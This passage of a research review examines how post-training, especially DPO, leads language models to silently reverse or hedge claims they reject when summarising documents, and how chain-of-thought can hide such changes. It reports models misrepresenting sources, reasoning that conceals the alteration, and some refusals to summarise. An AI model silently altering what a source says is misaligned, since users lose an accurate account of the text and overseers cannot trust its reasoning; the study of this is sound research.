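| OLMo-3, 7 billion | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3, 32 billion | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

DPO added the most to the gap in every case, and the last stage changed little, but DPO's share varied. In a training run of their own, the researchers measured a gap of 9.7 points after SFT and 21.8 after DPO, so SFT alone had produced over 40% of the final gap.

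They also say that DPO changed the main kind of failure from hedging, such as "claims" in place of "confirmed", to silent reversal. Their figures for the larger Tulu-3 on rejected safety claims don't quite show this:

| Type of summary | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90.9% | 36.3% |
| Hedged | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Silently reversed | 6.2% | 46.9% |

In Tulu-3, reversal was already more common than hedging after SFT, and hedging rose slightly after DPO. The model also had no disclaimers after SFT, so these results don't support the researchers' statement that DPO "trains away" the hedges and disclaimers that would have made the change visible. In the 32-billion-weight OLMo-3, summaries with an added correction rose from 0.5% to 6.0% across all the rejected claims, and silent reversals rose from 4.6% to 11.3%, so visible and invisible failures both increased. DPO greatly increased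 silent reversal in Tulu-3, but it may not do so in general.

### Before and after post-training

None of the 22 checkpoints is a base model, meaning one that has had no post-training. To include one, Zahraei and colleagues took a different kind of measurement on the 7-billion-weight OLMo-3. They sampled 128 summaries of each document from the finished model, sorted them into faithful and unfaithful ones, and had each earlier version score them:

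$$s(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\left[\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y)\right]$$

The score measures how much the prompt with the document, $x$, raises the log-probability of the summary $y$, averaged over the summary's $|y|$ tokens. Subtracting $\log P(y)$ stops a summary from scoring well just because its wording is likely in general.

Every version of the model scored faithful summaries higher more often than not. The finished model did so less often than the base model on safety topics, with the sharpest drop at DPO, but more often on other topics. In this model, post-training seems to have made faithful summaries less likely only on safety topics.

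*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three small base models with their instruction-tuned versions on harmless facts. For example, the prompt stated that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and the model had to complete a sentence about his sport. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
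|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made all three models much less likely to follow a single false sentence, although its effects were less consistent in the capital-city tests. Tuning made little difference when a longer passage supported the same falsehood. Pandere and colleagues found that at least eight of the ten attention heads with the most influence on the choice were the same before and after tuning. They conclude that tuning adjusts the strength of existing heads rather than building a new mechanism.

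The single-sentence prompt may overstate how faithful the base models are. It states the false sentence and then repeats its opening words, so a model that only continues patterns will copy the ending. Some of the drop may come from tuned models repeating text less automatically. As in the capital-city tests, the prompt also doesn't say which source to use.

### Safety training and stored knowledge

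Zahraei and colleagues tested the effect of safety training by removing it. They started with the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and followed Tulu-3's post-training recipe twice, once with all the data and once without the examples that a language model had labelled as safety-related. To keep the amount of training the same, they repeated some of the remaining examples. These are the gaps in percentage points:

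| Stage and data | Safety topics | Facts and mathematics | Contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| SFT, no safety data | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 |
| DPO, all data | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 |
| DPO, no safety data | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 |

When trained without the safety data, the final model was more faithful on safety topics and slightly less faithful on facts and mathematics. Zahraei and colleagues infer that the model is unfaithful on safety topics because it has learned to avoid or correct harmful claims. On plain facts, they attribute the unfaithfulness to stored knowledge overriding the text, not to safety training.

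The experiment supports this distinction, but most of the effect must come from something other than safety data, perhaps a general preference for true answers in the remaining data. Removing the safety data closed less than a fifth of the gap on safety topics. DPO still widened that gap by 18.0 points without the safety examples, compared with 23.3 points with them. The filter did work in other respects, since the model's average score on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4. The 4.2-point change on facts and mathematics amounts to about ten documents from one training run, so chance could explain it.

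The researchers also checked whether the Tulu-3 reward model, a separate model trained to give preferred answers higher scores, could be the cause. They wrote a faithful and an unfaithful response to each document and compared the scores. The reward model scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% on safety topics. For plain factual errors, such as the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth, it did so in only 23.1%.

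These preferences don't match Tulu-3's failures well. The reward model scored the faithful response higher in 71.6% of pairs in one of the two stereotype categories and 93.9% in the other. But the finished 8-billion-weight Tulu-3 was faithful to only 50.0% of documents about stereotypes, compared with 67.3% of documents with factual errors. When the researchers replaced their templates with summaries written by models, the reward model showed no significant preference on safety topics.

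Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the effect of DPO from that of its data. A model might learn the same preferences from the same pairs under another training method. Testing this would require training matching models with several methods. DPO can also make a model rely more on its source. *SFAD* (2026) reports that a model relied less on stored knowledge after DPO on pairs that favoured the text than after SFT alone.

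### Reasoning before the summary

One might expect a model to stay closer to a document if it first thinks about what the document claims. The researchers tested this with a prompt that asked for a chain of thought, meaning written reasoning before the answer. The gap widened in 17 of the 22 checkpoints, including several of the larger models:

| Model | Gap, summary only | Gap, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
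| Llama-3.1, 70 billion weights | 26.1 | 40.7 |
| Aya Expanse, 32 billion | 21.1 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.8 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3 | 32.1 |
| Tulu-3, 70 billion | 31.4 | 26.5 |

Reasoning widened the gap most consistently on facts and mathematics, where it did so in every checkpoint except Claude. On safety topics, it widened the gap in 13 checkpoints and narrowed it in nine. In mathematics, one reason is that a model reasoning about a wrong integral may solve the problem and then report its own result, as GPT-4o did in its reasoning for 18.4% of the rejected mathematical claims.

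With reasoning, Claude summarised far fewer claims faithfully, but the gap between accepted and rejected claims barely changed. The share summarised faithfully fell from 66.7% to 10.3% for rejected claims and from 99.0% to 42.4% for accepted ones. Claude often described the document as fabricated, satirical or hypothetical.

Claude was right in one sense, since the researchers had made the documents from templates. In one output, Claude noted that the document stated its conclusion but "provides no specific data". A real report would contain more detail, so some of this drop may reflect suspicion of the test documents rather than how Claude would treat a real one.

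Readers couldn't always tell from the reasoning that the model was changing the claim. For 65.1% of the rejected claims, Claude's reasoning included an argument that the document was untrustworthy, as a justification for not reporting the claim. When GPT-4o's reasoning went wrong, it most often discussed the document's structure or style without mentioning any change. Zahraei and colleagues consider Claude's pattern more dangerous in practice because the reasoning looks responsible. But in these cases readers can at least see that Claude rejected the source, whereas they can't tell from GPT-4o's reasoning that anything was changed.

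*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on written reasoning. Eight models answered questions about well-known and obscure subjects after being shown a false statement, and the instructions varied. In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two of the instructions. The reasoning in these pairs was almost as similar (0.784 on a scale of text similarity) as in pairs with matching answers (0.817). Reasoning about unrelated questions scored 0.140.

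In one example, a false statement described the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude listed the same facts about his comet and his guitar teaching in two responses, but partly accepted the false occupation in one and rejected it in the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts. Those phrases can show which source the model chose, so the scores probably understate how much the full reasoning differed.

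These models still followed a clear instruction when they reasoned. When the prompt told them to reason and answer only from the document, they gave the document's false answer 95.0% to 99.0% of the time. The false answers were mostly harmless errors about people and creative works, unlike many of the claims in the summary tests.

### Real health posts

Zahraei and colleagues also tested seven models on 328 real Reddit posts that contained health misinformation and averaged 38 words. The posts had no accepted version for comparison, so the researchers reported only the share of unfaithful summaries. That share ranged from 37.2% to 45.7% without reasoning and from 16.8% to 41.8% with it. Reasoning reduced the share in all seven models, the opposite of its usual effect on the research announcements. For Gemma-3 12B, it fell from 43.0% to 16.8%.

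Silent reversal almost disappeared, occurring in only two of 4,592 responses. Most unfaithful summaries hedged instead. The researchers suggest that informal posts state their claims less forcefully, so models soften them rather than reverse them.

They treat these rates as a lower bound on how often training makes models unfaithful, but the rates could also be too high. "The user claims that" may be a fair way to describe a Reddit post, even though the same phrasing would weaken a study's conclusion. Without true posts for comparison, we can't tell how often the models would have used the same words for a claim they accepted.

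### An instruction that can backfire

For 15 of the checkpoints, the researchers then added an instruction to the summary prompt to "report ONLY what the document states", to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment about whether the claim was true, and to be strictly faithful to the source. The table shows faithful summaries of rejected claims for some of these models.

| Model | Without instruction | With instruction | Change in points |
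|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 96.1% | +17.5 |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion weights | 69.6% | 86.8% | +17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.2% | 97.0% | +13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | 75.5% | +8.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 89.9% | 87.8% | −2.1 |
| Tulu-3, 8 billion | 73.2% | 68.0% | −5.2 |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 86.7% | 80.1% | −6.6 |

The median change was a gain of 8.8 points. Zahraei and colleagues say that the instruction made five of the 15 models worse, but their results show losses in four and no change in the fifth, an early OLMo-3 checkpoint.

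The instruction had little effect on accepted claims. GPT-4o's share of faithful summaries rose from 99.1% to 99.7%, while the smaller Llama's fell from 97.1% to 95.5%. Since most of these documents state accepted facts, this suggests that the instruction reduces accuracy at most slightly when the text is right.

Even where the instruction helped overall, its effect varied by topic. It raised Claude's faithful summaries from 64.3% to 91.3% on mathematics but only from 25.2% to 39.7% on stereotypes. Claude often refused to summarise harmful claims, which an instruction not to add knowledge doesn't prohibit. GPT-4o improved from 58.9% to 96.8% on stereotypes but still sometimes reversed a claim. One document stated that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous, and GPT-4o's summary reported "no empirical evidence" for this.

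Similar wording also did not close the gap in another format. The prompt asked what each study concluded and told models to answer only from the document, not from their own knowledge. The larger Llama-3.1 still had a gap of 39.1 points, compared with 26.1 for plain summaries. Gemma-3 27B's gap was only 2.5 points. In a third format, models had to extract the conclusion in the document's own language. Claude's gap was 45.4 points, the largest in the study.

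### The loss of honest disclaimers

The worst result was for Gemma-3 12B on stereotypes, where the share of faithful summaries fell from 86.9% to 60.6% with the instruction. Without it, the model had often reported the claim and then added a separate note that the claim was wrong, which the researchers count as faithful. The instruction banned opinions and judgments, and the notes disappeared. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the instruction removed the one behaviour that let the model both report the source and be honest about its disagreement.

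This explains only part of the fall. Across all topics, about 60 of Gemma's summaries of rejected claims (6.4%) had such notes. Even if all of them had been about stereotypes, they would make up only 21% of that category. Dropping the note but keeping the claim would still have been faithful, so Gemma must have started changing or avoiding claims that it had previously reported.

Other models also don't fit the explanation. Gemma-3 27B used disclaimers for 24.4% of the rejected safety claims, yet the same instruction raised its share of faithful summaries on stereotypes by 11.0 points. The finished 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 used no disclaimers for the safety claims, and its share of faithful summaries on stereotypes fell by 11.7 points with that instruction.

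The disclaimers are still worth keeping. In one example, a summary reports a document's claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, then adds in brackets that this contradicts established evidence. Models outside the Gemma family rarely added such disclaimers without prompting. GPT-4o did so for 0.2% of the rejected claims and Claude for 2.1%.

A prompt could tell the model to report the document's claim in full and put any doubts in a separate note. Zahraei and colleagues didn't test such a prompt. It would avoid asking the model to hide an objection, but it might also produce notes on claims that are true or merely unfamiliar.

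### Retraining with different preferences

Zahraei and colleagues also tried to fix the problem in training. They took the 8-billion-weight Tulu-3 after SFT and ran DPO with 1,119 new pairs, in which the preferred answer was a faithful summary of a rejected claim and the other an unfaithful one. The resulting model had a gap of 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the version trained on the original preferences. Its faithful summaries of rejected claims rose from 74.1% to 86.7%. (This comparison used no system prompt, so the figures differ slightly from those above.)

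This is a larger improvement than the instruction achieved in most models, but the comparison leaves out the starting point for the retraining, which was Tulu-3 after SFT alone. That model had a gap of only 6.3 points and summarised 88.4% of the rejected claims faithfully, so the new DPO stage made it slightly less faithful. Much of the improvement over the original version may have come from removing the original DPO pairs rather than from training on the new ones.

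Leaving them out could also have removed some of the abilities and safeguards that DPO was meant to add. The researchers didn't test the retrained model's safety or general abilities. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) shows that such losses can be large. Fine-tuning an older model, Vicuna-7B, on tasks that depend on a supplied text made it more faithful but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. Shorter answers explained only part of the drop, since scores also fell considerably among answers of similar length.

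Training on supplied texts can also make a model less accurate when the text is wrong or missing. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on health, law, economics and psychology. Fine-tuning with more source material made them more accurate when they had a supporting text, but generally less accurate when they had no text or one that contradicted the right answer.
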